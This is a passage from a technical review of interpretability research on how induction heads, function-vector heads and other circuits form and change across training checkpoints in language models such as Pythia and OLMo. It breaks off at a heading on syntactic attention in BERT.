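The team also ran more than 50,000 head ablations across successive checkpoints. In the small attention-only models, nearly all of the in-context gain depended on induction heads from the start of the phase change to the end of training. It is therefore unlikely that another mechanism first produced the gain in these models and induction heads took over later. The results for models with MLPs are harder to interpret because part of the gain may come from interactions between heads and neurons. The team did not run these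 ablations on the full-scale models.

One of the paper's unexplained results illustrates the risk of ablating only the final model. In a six-layer attention-only model, ablating a head that was not an induction head changed the predictions much as undoing the phase change would have. The checkpoints show that this head developed in the second half of training, long after the phase change was over. Someone with only the final weights might conclude that the head had helped to cause the phase change.

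Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows.

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They produce some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They produce most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

Some of the mechanistic evidence for large models comes from individual heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that did more than copy. One head that passed the random-token test also attended to the matching word when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another helped sort made-up phrases such as "purple frog" into categories, with about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. These cases make it plausible that induction heads contribute to harder tasks, but a few examples can't show how much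 of the model's in-context learning they account for.

### Changing the training itself

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tested the claim by making induction heads form earlier, later or less strongly. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, they estimated which training texts contributed most to induction heads in Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. They then repeated the part of training in which the heads form, either ignoring those texts or inserting extra copies. The selected texts made up at most 10% of the data, and many were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX files. Ignoring them delayed or weakened the heads, while repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random texts had almost no effect.

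In-context learning improved or worsened along with the induction heads, which Chen and colleagues present as direct causal evidence of a link. The experiment shows directly that the selected texts affect both, but it doesn't rule out that repetitive text could also teach a model to use its context in ways that don't involve induction heads. The heads reached similar scores in the end whether the team removed or repeated the texts, so the texts mainly affected the timing.

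Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried to prevent copying by training a 1-billion-parameter model with no training signal at positions where a pair of adjacent tokens repeated an earlier pair. An induction head could predict the tokens at these positions, which made up 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. At step 5,000, the model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control model, trained without the signal at the same number of randomly chosen positions, reached 93.5%, so the loss of copying was not simply due to less training signal.

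The suppressed model had no phase change, but it still learned from examples in the prompt. The team tested it on 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as naming Cairo after seeing other countries with their capitals. It averaged 19.5% accuracy, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. On some tasks, the correct answer happened to appear among the examples, so a model could copy it. When the researchers removed those cases, the suppressed model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, and both acquired the ability at similar points in training.

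This is strong evidence that such abilities don't have to wait for the usual phase change. The suppressed model still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so the abilities may still depend on them. The main comparison also used only one run of each kind. Şahin and colleagues found that the 50th-versus-500th-token measure mostly reflects copying, and that function-vector heads, which represent the task that the examples demonstrate, still formed and mattered. The phase change is therefore a good marker for the start of in-context copying but a poor one for in-context learning in general.

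### Which subcircuits set the timing

None of this explains why the heads form so suddenly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied this in a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. The network was given two labeled images of handwritten characters and had to label a third image that matched one of them. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network had to use the context to find the answer. It first learned to pick one of the two labels shown, which gave 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

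Ablating the finished network's strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, even though that head could solve the task with 98% accuracy when all the others in its layer were off. When the researchers trained the network with only one second-layer head active, whichever head they chose learned the task, but later than the full network did. The extra heads were therefore unnecessary in the end but had made learning faster, which nobody could have discovered by ablating the finished network.

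To find out what delays the phase change, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they fixed part of the circuit's activity to what it would be if that part already worked perfectly, and let the rest learn. Suppose a network's output is the product of three numbers, a × b × c, and the target is 1. Training then changes a at a rate proportional to b × c. If b and c are both 0.1, this factor is only 0.01, so a barely changes. If b and c are fixed at 1, the factor is 100 times larger and a starts moving toward 1 immediately. Three parts that would each learn smoothly alone can therefore produce a plateau and then a jump when they depend on one another.

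Singh and colleagues applied this to a version of the network with one second-layer head.

- Supplying only the previous-token attention pattern left a similar plateau and jump.
- When the first layer also passed on the correct information from the start, the jump took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000.
- Supplying everything except copying made the loss fall smoothly, with no plateau.
- When the previous-token step and copying both worked from the start, matching also learned fairly smoothly.

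They concluded that three subcircuits set the timing: the previous-token step, the matching of the query to the right earlier position, and the copying of the label to the output. Researchers had paid less attention to copying because it seemed easy.

Changing the data confirmed that the subcircuits can cause separate delays. The network took longer to learn matching, but not copying, when the data had more kinds of character. Adding more possible labels made copying much slower to learn and didn't affect matching. Both changes postponed the phase change, so knowing when it happened isn't enough to tell which subcircuit was late. These results come from a small network trained on an artificial task, and a large language model may have other bottlenecks.

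### Nineteen quantities, three of which matter

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, approached the same question mathematically. Their simplified two-layer transformer receives N items, each followed by its label, then one of the items again, and must output that item's label. They assumed that the weights start at zero, that each update uses the average over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction. They proved that, under these assumptions, 19 numbers describe all the weights throughout training, however large the model. With vectors of length 16, for example, the model has 7,168 weights.

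In their experiments, only three of the 19 became large, and these three make up an induction head:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it, which is the previous-token step;
- β makes the final item attend to the label that follows its earlier occurrence;
- γ sends the label found there to the output.

When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the head formed in much the same way but slightly faster, so the other 16 were not needed as a temporary aid.

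The three quantities emerge in the order γ, β, α, so the previous-token step comes last. One would probably guess the reverse from the finished circuit, because the induction head uses information that the previous-token head supplies. The previous-token step can come last because an untrained attention layer spreads its attention evenly over everything before the current position, so it retrieves a weak signal from every earlier item. Each item's signal is strongest at its own label, where it is mixed with the fewest other tokens. This weak signal is enough for β to start growing. Once β and γ are in place, there is strong pressure on α to grow, which makes the signal clearer.

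γ takes time proportional to N, while β and α take time proportional to N². Doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the induction head take about four times as long to form, at least when N is large, and simulations matched this prediction. For the timing proof, Muşat and colleagues also assumed that only the three quantities can change and that the question always concerns the last pair. In an ordinary language model, a previous-token head might form early because it is useful for something else, so the order is a hypothesis to check there.

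### Forecasting the date

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a formula that gives the date in language models trained on ordinary text. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters for 1 billion tokens each, varied the settings, and saved 30 checkpoints per run. After adding six Pythia models, they had 35 runs in which induction heads formed. The resulting formula is

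N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38, with T = e^13.26 ≈ 574,000

N is now the number of training tokens at which the heads begin to form, B is the number of sequences per update and C is their length in tokens. When the batch size B doubles, the heads begin to form after about 1.55 times as many tokens but 23% fewer updates, because each update covers twice as many tokens. Model size had no significant effect between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, but the evidence for this is limited because every model above 350 million parameters was a Pythia model with the same batch size and sequence length.

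Across the runs used to fit it, the formula's values correlate with the observed dates at r = 0.986. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the formula five times on 28 of the runs, each time predicting the other seven. When they used prefix-matching scores to define the date, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the held-out runs. Two more random seeds for six of the settings gave similar dates.

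Longer sequences made induction heads appear after fewer updates, while a longer context delays them in the analysis by Muşat and colleagues. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer sequence of ordinary text provides more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs to learn from, whereas in an artificial recall task it mainly adds wrong answers to choose from. When they varied only the share of training sequences with repeated pairs, the heads grew faster with more repetition, but the point in training when they began to form did not clearly change.

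To identify afterwards when induction heads formed, rather than forecast it, Aoyama and colleagues fitted three connected straight lines to the prefix-matching scores from a run's checkpoints and used the first bend as the date. This requires checkpoints on both sides of the event. They note that OLMo's first available checkpoint after the start of training comes at about 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late. The method also works best when the change is sharp, but *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found a gradual rise in models of about 1 billion parameters trained on DCLM, a web-text collection.

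A forecast needs only the batch size and sequence length, which developers know before training starts, so they can later check it against the run. For Pythia's settings, the formula gives about 820 million tokens, or step 391. Pythia has checkpoints on either side, at steps 256 and 512, though its first release lacked them. The Pythia runs were among those used to fit the formula, so they don't test it independently.

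The small models of Olsson and colleagues provide a rough outside check on the formula. They processed about a million tokens per update, or about 128 sequences if all had the full length of 8,192 tokens. The formula then predicts a date of about 0.37 billion tokens, well before the observed window of 1 to 3 billion. Some of the gap may arise because the formula predicts the first rise in prefix matching, while Olsson and colleagues chose their window from the in-context gain. Their sequences were also four times as long as any used in the fit, and their warm-up lasted much longer. Still, the mismatch suggests that the formula may need to be refitted for a different training recipe.

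## Which attention heads did the work at different times

Checkpoints can show when a model began copying from earlier text, but the timing alone doesn't tell us which heads did the copying. We can't assume they were the same heads that copy in the finished model. In tests on several models, some of those heads had learned to copy early and kept doing it, but many others had not.

### Two ways to search the checkpoints

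Suppose a finished model has four induction heads. Backward tracking measures those four at every earlier checkpoint. This is quick, and all four curves end high because the heads were chosen for their high final scores. If a fifth head did most of the copying for the first tenth of training and then stopped, backward tracking would miss it, even with more checkpoints.

Independent screening applies the same test to every head at every checkpoint, regardless of what the final model contains. It would find the fifth head and show whether any of the four developed late in training.

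A common way to compare the heads found at two checkpoints is the Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits have four heads each and share two of them, they contain six different heads in total, so their overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits that share no heads score 0.

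### Induction heads in three models

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Yongzhong Xu screened every head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters that uses about 1 billion per token. Xu reports ten checkpoints per model, although the paper's limitations section gives eight for OLMoE.

The screen used 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B occurs once and A then appears again. For each head, Xu divided the attention from the second A to B by the average attention to other positions. A head with a score of at least 50 counted as an induction head. A model's first induction circuit was the set of heads that passed at the earliest checkpoint where any did. Xu then compared this circuit with the model's final one.

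| Model | Heads in final circuit | Overlap of first and final circuits | Example of a head that dropped out | Example of a head that joined late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 0.33 | L5H7, from 164 to about 50 | L7H0, up to 113 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 0.33 | none | L12H8, from 1 to 56 |
| OLMoE | 4 | 0.29 | L7H15, from 165 to 3 | L9H8, from 25 to 165 |

L5H7 stands for head 7 in layer 5, and the numbers beside the heads are their scores on the screen.

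OLMo and Pythia both have an overlap of 0.33 between their first and final circuits, but the circuits changed differently. OLMo's circuit gained heads without losing any. Since it ended with three, an overlap of one third means that it began with one, and tracking the final heads backward would have missed none of the original heads. Pythia's figures fit a first circuit of five heads, two of which survived and were later joined by one more, which gives an overlap of 2/6. Tracking the final three heads backward would have missed three of the original five, including L5H7, which at first scored almost as high as the leading head.

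Even OLMo may have had a short-lived induction head, because Xu counts three heads above the threshold at 23 billion tokens, when at most two of the final three had crossed it. Comparing only the first and last circuits would miss a head that formed and disappeared between them.

Backward tracking would also have made the circuits look settled very early. About two-thirds of the final induction heads had passed the screen within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. That figure is correct, but it leaves out heads that passed early and later dropped out. Some heads did stay strong from early on. Pythia's strongest final induction head, L4H4, was also the strongest when the circuit formed, and it scored between 147 and 182 at every sampled checkpoint from then on.

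When Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100, the overlaps stayed between 0.2 and 0.5, so the turnover does not depend on one threshold. The exact values are less reliable because the circuits are tiny. L5H7 ended close to the threshold, and if it had stayed in the final circuit, Pythia's overlap would have been 3/6 instead of 2/6. The dates are also uncertain because the sampled checkpoints are far apart.

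### What became of the heads that dropped out

A head that no longer shows the induction pattern may still help with copying in some other way. To test this, Xu ablated the heads that had lost the pattern and measured the change in accuracy on the random-token task. As a control, Xu also ablated random heads from the same layers.

All three heads that dropped out of Pythia's circuit had become attention sinks, which send most of their attention to the first token of any text. They had contributed to accuracy when the circuit formed, since ablating them at that checkpoint lowered it by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training they no longer did. Ablating them then raised accuracy by 0.3 points, which was no worse than ablating random heads, while ablating the final circuit lowered it by 3.8 points.

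OLMoE's strongest dropouts developed differently. L6H1, for example, fell from 156 to 1 on the induction screen but became a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to that token's previous occurrence. Ablating it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Ablating L10H2, an OLMoE head that became a sink, changed accuracy by only 0.3 points, about the same as ablating a random head. Even within one model, then, a head's later role predicted whether ablating it still affected accuracy.

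Finding the earlier copy of a token is part of the induction task, so L6H1 was still part of the circuit after its role changed. The induction circuit in GPT-2 seems to divide the task similarly. Xu also ablated L3H15, an OLMoE head that had been a duplicate-token head throughout and never scored above 1 for induction. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads. Independent screening can therefore find heads that later dropped out of the circuit, but it misses heads that contribute through a pattern the screen doesn't measure.

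These ablations have some weaknesses. Accuracy on the task was only about 4–5% by the end of training, so chance differences could affect the results, although Xu guarded against this by using four to eight random controls. Induction heads turned into duplicate-token heads only in OLMoE. Testing on random tokens measures only one skill, so a sink that no longer helps copy them could still do something useful in ordinary text.

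The number of sinks rose from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. At every threshold Xu tried, no head that had become a sink stopped being one, so backward tracking would have worked for sinks.

### Turnover in other circuits

Xu had only one training run of each model, so some of the turnover could be peculiar to those runs. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied ten random seeds of Pythia 410M as well as Pythia 1B. They tested subject-verb agreement, such as whether a model correctly prefers "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

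At each checkpoint, they tested whether each head was necessary by replacing its activity with its average. They tested whether it was sufficient by giving it the activity it would have had if the subject had been "key" instead of "keys", and checking whether the model switched to the other verb.

Pythia 1B handled 99.0% of the sentence pairs correctly at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training, so its behaviour gives little hint of any internal change. But at step 2,000, two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all the information about number from the subject to the position of the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important one, and it still was when training ended. None of the eleven models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at step 143,000. In some models this could mean that only one of the three was replaced, but it still shows that turnover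 is not limited to induction or to a few unusual runs.

The circuit's neurons were more stable than its heads, so whether the circuit stayed the same depends on which parts one counts. For each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues estimated the smallest group of top-ranked neurons at the subject that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient for agreement. In Pythia 1B, this group had 42 neurons at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. All 21 came from the earlier group, and 18 of them were still in the final one. As the layer-13 head took over from the old head, most of the important neurons switched to working with it.

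A head that helps early in training can later hurt performance. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) follows three heads in layer 7 on a single task. L7H4 contributed early, L7H5 was prominent at step 3,000, and L7H2 still helped at the final checkpoint. By step 32,000, removing either L7H4 or L7H5 improved the result. Someone who ablated them only at that point would have judged them harmful and had no reason to suspect that they had helped earlier.

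Very small models may have less turnover in which heads do the work. Chen and colleagues, who made induction heads form earlier or later by changing the training data, also tracked the weaker induction heads in a 14-million-parameter model. Those heads kept their copying behaviour throughout training, and the team suggests that circuits in small models are relatively rigid.

### From induction heads to function-vector heads

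Some induction heads seem to have switched to a harder computation during training. When a prompt contains examples such as "hot: cold, tall: short", certain heads produce a pattern of activity that represents the task (here, giving the opposite). Adding this pattern to the model's activity can make the model do the task even when the prompt has no useful examples. Researchers call the pattern a function vector and the heads that produce it function-vector heads, or FV heads.

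In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function vector (FV) heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They calculated an FV score for each head.

1. Average the head's activity over many prompts that demonstrate a task correctly.
2. Take prompts for the same task and shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate it.
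3. On these shuffled prompts, replace the head's activity with the average from step 1 and measure how much the model's score for the correct answer rises.

Induction heads and FV heads were defined as the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. Zero overlap is weaker evidence that the groups are distinct in small models, because 2% of the 48 heads in Pythia-70M is a single head. The two scores were also correlated. In most models, the FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads ranked similarly high for FV score.

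This correlation makes a simple ablation misleading, because removing the best induction heads also removes some heads that represent the task. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations with what they call exclusion. When they ablated induction heads, they kept any head in the top 2% by FV score, and when they ablated FV heads, they kept any head in the top 2% by induction score.

The study measured few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after ten examples in the prompt, on 19 tasks. Without exclusion, ablating either kind of head lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads, and ablating FV heads lowered it most. With exclusion, ablating induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating FV heads still caused a large drop, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter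 model, the two effects were similar.

The ranking reversed on the older measure of in-context learning, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Much of the apparent conflict with earlier research therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to name two different abilities. Şahin and colleagues later found further evidence of this when they calculated the older measure only on tokens that copying could not predict, and an ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump during training.

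Yin and Steinhardt measured the seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000, but few-shot accuracy had already begun to rise when the induction heads appeared. Someone with only the final weights would have found that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on FV heads, and might have guessed that the ability began with those heads. That guess would have dated its start about 15,000 steps too late.

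Many of the heads that ended up as strong FV heads had induction scores earlier in training as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell while their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction, as those that ended up as induction heads had low FV scores throughout training.

They apparently used final scores to choose which heads to follow individually, so they were tracking backward. This is enough to show that many FV heads started out as induction heads, but not what share of all early induction heads became FV heads, because heads that turned into attention sinks, for instance, would not have been selected.

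Yin and Steinhardt offer two possible explanations for the one-way change. Induction may give the model a simple way to use examples, which some heads later replace with a better one. This fits the timing but doesn't explain the FV heads whose induction scores were low throughout. Alternatively, the heads may do both jobs at the end, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention now serves several purposes. In that case, FV heads with low induction scores should matter less, but ablating just those heads did substantial damage.

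Yin and Steinhardt proposed testing the stepping-stone idea by removing induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues came closest to this experiment when they discouraged a model from copying. FV heads still formed in that model, so they don't require a full set of strong induction heads, though they may need a few weak ones.

### Algorithms that outlast their components

If heads keep changing roles, the model's method might be changing too. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested this on Pythia models in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. Their most detailed case was indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

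They first worked out how the finished Pythia-160M does this.

1. Induction heads detect that one of the names has occurred before. Larger models also use duplicate-token heads for this.
2. Another group, called S-inhibition heads, uses this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Name-mover heads attend to the other name and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

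Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. On another task, the model had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a sequence, help with this. The main successor head lost this behaviour late in training, just as a head in another layer was developing it.

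To check whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much the model relied on each step at successive checkpoints. For the link between S-inhibition heads and name movers, for example, they calculated

share = (effect of ablating the S-inhibition heads) / (effect of ablating all heads that feed the name movers)

where both effects pass through the name movers. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads together. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of them shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

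This is good evidence that the algorithm survived the turnover. Tigges and colleagues selected the heads afresh at each checkpoint instead of following the final ones. But they derived the algorithm's steps from a finished model, and they started measuring only when all the types of head were present. The test would have missed an earlier solution that worked differently. They also warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

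Another difficulty is that researchers often judge heads by their effect on the output while the model's output layer is still learning. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) took the internal state of Pythia 1B at step 1,000 after "The keys to the cabinet". When they decoded it with the output layer from the same checkpoint, it favoured "is", but with the final output layer it favoured the correct "are". A head could therefore seem idle early in training because the output layer can't yet turn the information it supplies into the right prediction. But Pythia's output layer reorganised mainly between steps 512 and 1,600, and the name mover in Pythia-160M lost its role at around step 14,000, so this problem probably doesn't explain that change.

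The indirect-object circuit looks less stable in another model, OLMo-2-1B. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that the circuit was 50–70% necessary for the task from 9 billion tokens to the end of the first training stage, but only 9–13% necessary after the anneals, the closing phase of training. Other components may have taken over the task, or they may have become better at compensating when the circuit's components are missing.

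### Deciding that two features are the same

Attention heads are easy to track across checkpoints. L4H4, for example, occupies the same place in the network at every checkpoint, so only its role can change. Features are harder to track because they have no fixed position. A feature is a direction in the network's activity, such as one that is strong when the text contains a plural noun. Researchers can train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint to find its features, but each autoencoder numbers them differently. He and colleagues point out that matching the lists afterwards is error-prone, because autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn partly different features.

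Crosscoders avoid the matching step by learning one set of features for several checkpoints at once. If aₜ(x) is the model's activity on text x at checkpoint t, the crosscoder calculates

f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ(x) + b)

and then reconstructs the activity at each checkpoint as

âₜ(x) = Dₜf(x) + cₜ

Here f(x) is a single list of feature strengths shared by all the checkpoints, and σ keeps most of the strengths at zero. The matrices Eₜ and Dₜ and the offsets b and cₜ are learned. A feature therefore has one strength for a given text but a separate direction at each checkpoint, stored as a column of Dₜ. Training penalises unnecessary use of features, so the column shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature isn't needed. The column's length indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

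In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were present at random initialisation and later decayed. Most others began to form around step 1,000, and in the smaller model most of these were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints.

At around step 1,000, however, most features changed direction so sharply that their old and new directions were almost at right angles. Such a feature persisted if it is identified by the texts that activate it, but was replaced by a different one if it is identified by its direction. The crosscoder can't show which description is right, because it is built on the assumption that a feature has the same strength at every checkpoint before scaling by the column's length. The problem is smaller later in training, when features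 turned gradually and their directions still clearly resembled those just after step 1,000.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked instead when each feature mattered. They fitted a crosscoder to Pythia 1B at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, estimated each feature's effect on subject-verb agreement at each checkpoint, and expressed the three effects as shares of their total. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so its effect was almost entirely at the last checkpoint. A feature for compound nouns had shares of 0.00, 1.00 and 0.00, so its effect was almost entirely at the middle one. Backward tracking would miss the compound-noun feature, and a crosscoder fitted only to the first and last checkpoints might miss it too.

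The shares for a feature that detected the word "woman" were 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34. The feature may have faded and returned, or the crosscoder may have treated two different things as one feature. Bayazit and colleagues warn that it is easy to treat features as stable concepts when they aren't, and that the choice of checkpoints can affect the conclusions.

Crosscoders can make features look more shared or more exclusive than they are. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the standard training objective favours shared features over exclusive ones, because a shared feature helps to reconstruct both models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which a shared feature seems exclusive to one model. In one crosscoder that compared a base model with its chat-tuned version, 265 of 16,384 features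 looked exclusive to the chat model. Many of these seemed to be artefacts, though some were clearly distinct. Both papers compare different models, but crosscoders for checkpoints use much the same objective. A feature's apparent emergence, disappearance or survival during training is therefore more convincing if ablating the feature at the relevant checkpoints has the expected effect.

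## Attention patterns and the abilities they accompany

Attention heads in finished models often have a distinctive pattern, in their weights or in where they attend, that seems to explain something the model can do. Such a pattern could matter in three ways. The finished model may depend on it, so that removing it damages the ability. It may make the ability easier to learn, so that training takes longer without it. Or the model may never learn the ability without it.

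Ablating an attention pattern in a finished model tests only whether an ability depends on it, as Barez and colleagues note for induction heads. Testing whether the pattern makes the ability easier to learn, or is necessary for it, requires interfering with the pattern during training. Researchers have done this for two patterns, one in the weights of previous-token heads and one in how models attend to grammatically related words, and have also tracked both across checkpoints.

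### Rotation in previous-token heads

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, studied the weights of previous-token heads, which supply the first step of an induction circuit. A head scores how strongly position i should attend to position j by combining the vectors xᵢ and xⱼ that represent the tokens there:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ

The matrix M is the product of the head's query and key weights. Multiplying a vector by a matrix can stretch the vector, turn it, or both. The matrix's eigenvalues, written λ, show how much of each it does, because real eigenvalues correspond to stretching and complex ones to turning. Li measures a head's rotation as

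D = Σ|Im λ| / Σ|λ|

where Im λ is the imaginary part of λ. If M is symmetric, swapping the two vectors leaves the score unchanged, all the eigenvalues are real, and D is 0. A matrix that turns a plane by 30° has a D of 0.5, and one that turns it by 90° has a D of 1. Random query and key weights give about 0.61, so a high value is not in itself a sign of learning.

Pythia also uses rotation to mark positions. Its rotary position embedding, or RoPE, takes a quarter of each head's query and key dimensions in pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For two tokens at distance Δ, each pair then adds a term of this form to the score:

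a·cos(Δθ) + b·sin(Δθ)

Here θ is the angle by which the pair turns from one position to the next. The cosine is the same one token back as one token forward, but the sine changes sign, so only the sine term depends on direction. Li's second measure is the share of a head's rotary weights that belongs to the sine terms. This share is 0.5 in a random network.

Li took the five strongest previous-token heads in each of seven finished models and ranked them by D among all the heads in the same model. Their median percentile was between 79 and 89 in the three models with RoPE, and between 14 and 26 in the four with other position schemes. If the position scheme made no difference, the chance that the three RoPE models would have the three highest medians would be 1 in 35.

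The finished RoPE models also depend on this rotation. Li removed the sine terms from one head at a time and measured the loss on an induction task. In Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, the loss rose most, from 0.52 to 2.24, when the terms were removed from the head with the highest previous-token score. The head with the largest effect was again the top-scoring one in Pythia-1.4B, and the second-highest in Llama 3 8B. For at least 92% of the heads, the removal changed the loss by less than 0.01.

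These results could mean that the head first became rotational and then learned to attend to the previous token. Alternatively, some heads may have been more rotational than others by chance at the start, and one of those learned to do this.

### When the rotation appeared

Li tested these ideas on 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-410M and Pythia-160M. Before downloading any checkpoints, Li preregistered three questions: whether the rotational pattern appears before the behaviour, when the contrast with other heads arises, and whether the pattern can be used to predict which head will become the previous-token head.

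At step 0, every head had the values expected from random weights. The head that became the previous-token head scored 0.01 for attending to the previous token, on a scale from 0 to 1. In both models, this score reached 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000. Between those two checkpoints, the head's share of sine terms rose from the 3rd or 4th percentile to between the 90th and 99th. Pythia has no checkpoints between these steps, and Li concludes that neither change clearly came first.

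The measurements are some evidence against the pattern being a precursor to the behaviour. By step 512, the behaviour's score had already made more than a third of its eventual rise, while the head's share of sine terms still ranked near the bottom among heads. A precursor should have stood out by then. The comparison is rough because it sets a score against a rank.

The contrast in D grew mostly after the circuit had formed. The median D across all heads fell from 0.61 to 0.395 in one model and 0.453 in the other as the amount of training text grew about a hundredfold, while the previous-token heads stayed near their starting value. A highly rotational head stands out in the final weights because the other heads lost rotation, but someone who saw only those weights would probably guess that this head had gained it. The head's share of sine terms did rise, but only slightly and slowly, from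 0.500 to 0.578.

The answer to the third question was no, because neither model's weights reliably indicated, before the circuit formed, which head would perform the function. Li relied on backward tracking, so the study could have missed an earlier previous-token head.

### Training without the rotation

Li tested whether the rotation was necessary by training small networks from scratch with penalties against it. The networks had two layers of four attention heads each. Each training sequence had its own randomly chosen rule for which token followed which, and the rule held 90% of the time. A network therefore needed an induction circuit to predict well.

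Some networks used RoPE. Others used learned absolute positions, as GPT-2 does, adding a separate learned vector for each position to the token's vector. One penalty suppressed the sine terms in the RoPE networks. Another pushed M to be symmetric in both kinds of network. Li trained each condition with five random seeds and preregistered four predictions.

The penalties delayed the circuit, but none prevented it from forming. Every group of networks eventually solved the task as well as the unconstrained ones.

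| Position scheme | Constraint | Time to form the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | none | 940 steps |
| RoPE | sine terms suppressed | about 1.4 times as long |
| RoPE | M symmetric | 1.66 times as long |
| Learned absolute | none | 600 steps |
| Learned absolute | M symmetric | 1,740 steps, 2.9 times as long |

When Li suppressed the sine terms, the networks built a previous-token head from cosines. Cosines alone can't distinguish one token back from one token forward, but these networks can't attend to later tokens, so favoring distance 1 in either direction is enough. With a symmetric M, the RoPE networks kept their sine terms and attended to the previous token in the same way as unconstrained networks.

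Li correctly predicted that the unconstrained networks with learned absolute positions would form the circuit first. The strong form of the prediction about suppressing the sine terms was wrong, as was the prediction about how a symmetric M would affect timing under RoPE. Li had predicted the opposite of the 2.9-fold delay and calls it the largest surprise.

The small networks learned an asymmetric solution first and took much longer to learn the symmetric one. This is surprising because the previous-token heads in finished models with learned absolute positions, such as GPT-2, look largely symmetric, which suggests that the symmetric solution is the easy one. Li points out that the large models had about a thousand times more data to learn it from. If they also began with an asymmetric solution, their final weights give a misleading picture of what was easy to learn, but Li's experiment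 can't show whether they did.

The delays are unlikely to be due to chance. In three of the four preregistered comparisons, every run in the slower group formed the circuit later than every run in the faster group. With five runs in each group, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 252. The delays are harder to interpret, because a penalty can slow training in other ways besides ruling out the easiest solution. Li reports from a companion study that helping networks towards the symmetric solution, without banning the asymmetric one, caused only a 1.3-fold delay. Much of the 2.9-fold delay may therefore come from the ban itself.

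Li's penalties ruled out particular ways of building the circuit, but the task still rewarded having one. *Patterning* (2026) describes an experiment that reduced this reward by giving less weight in training to the tokens that encourage induction, which almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Giving those tokens more weight made the heads form sooner and more strongly, and often produced three of them where an ordinary model had one or two. A circuit that forms even when its usual construction is ruled out can therefore still fail to form when training rewards it less.

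### Syntactic attention and grammar in BERT

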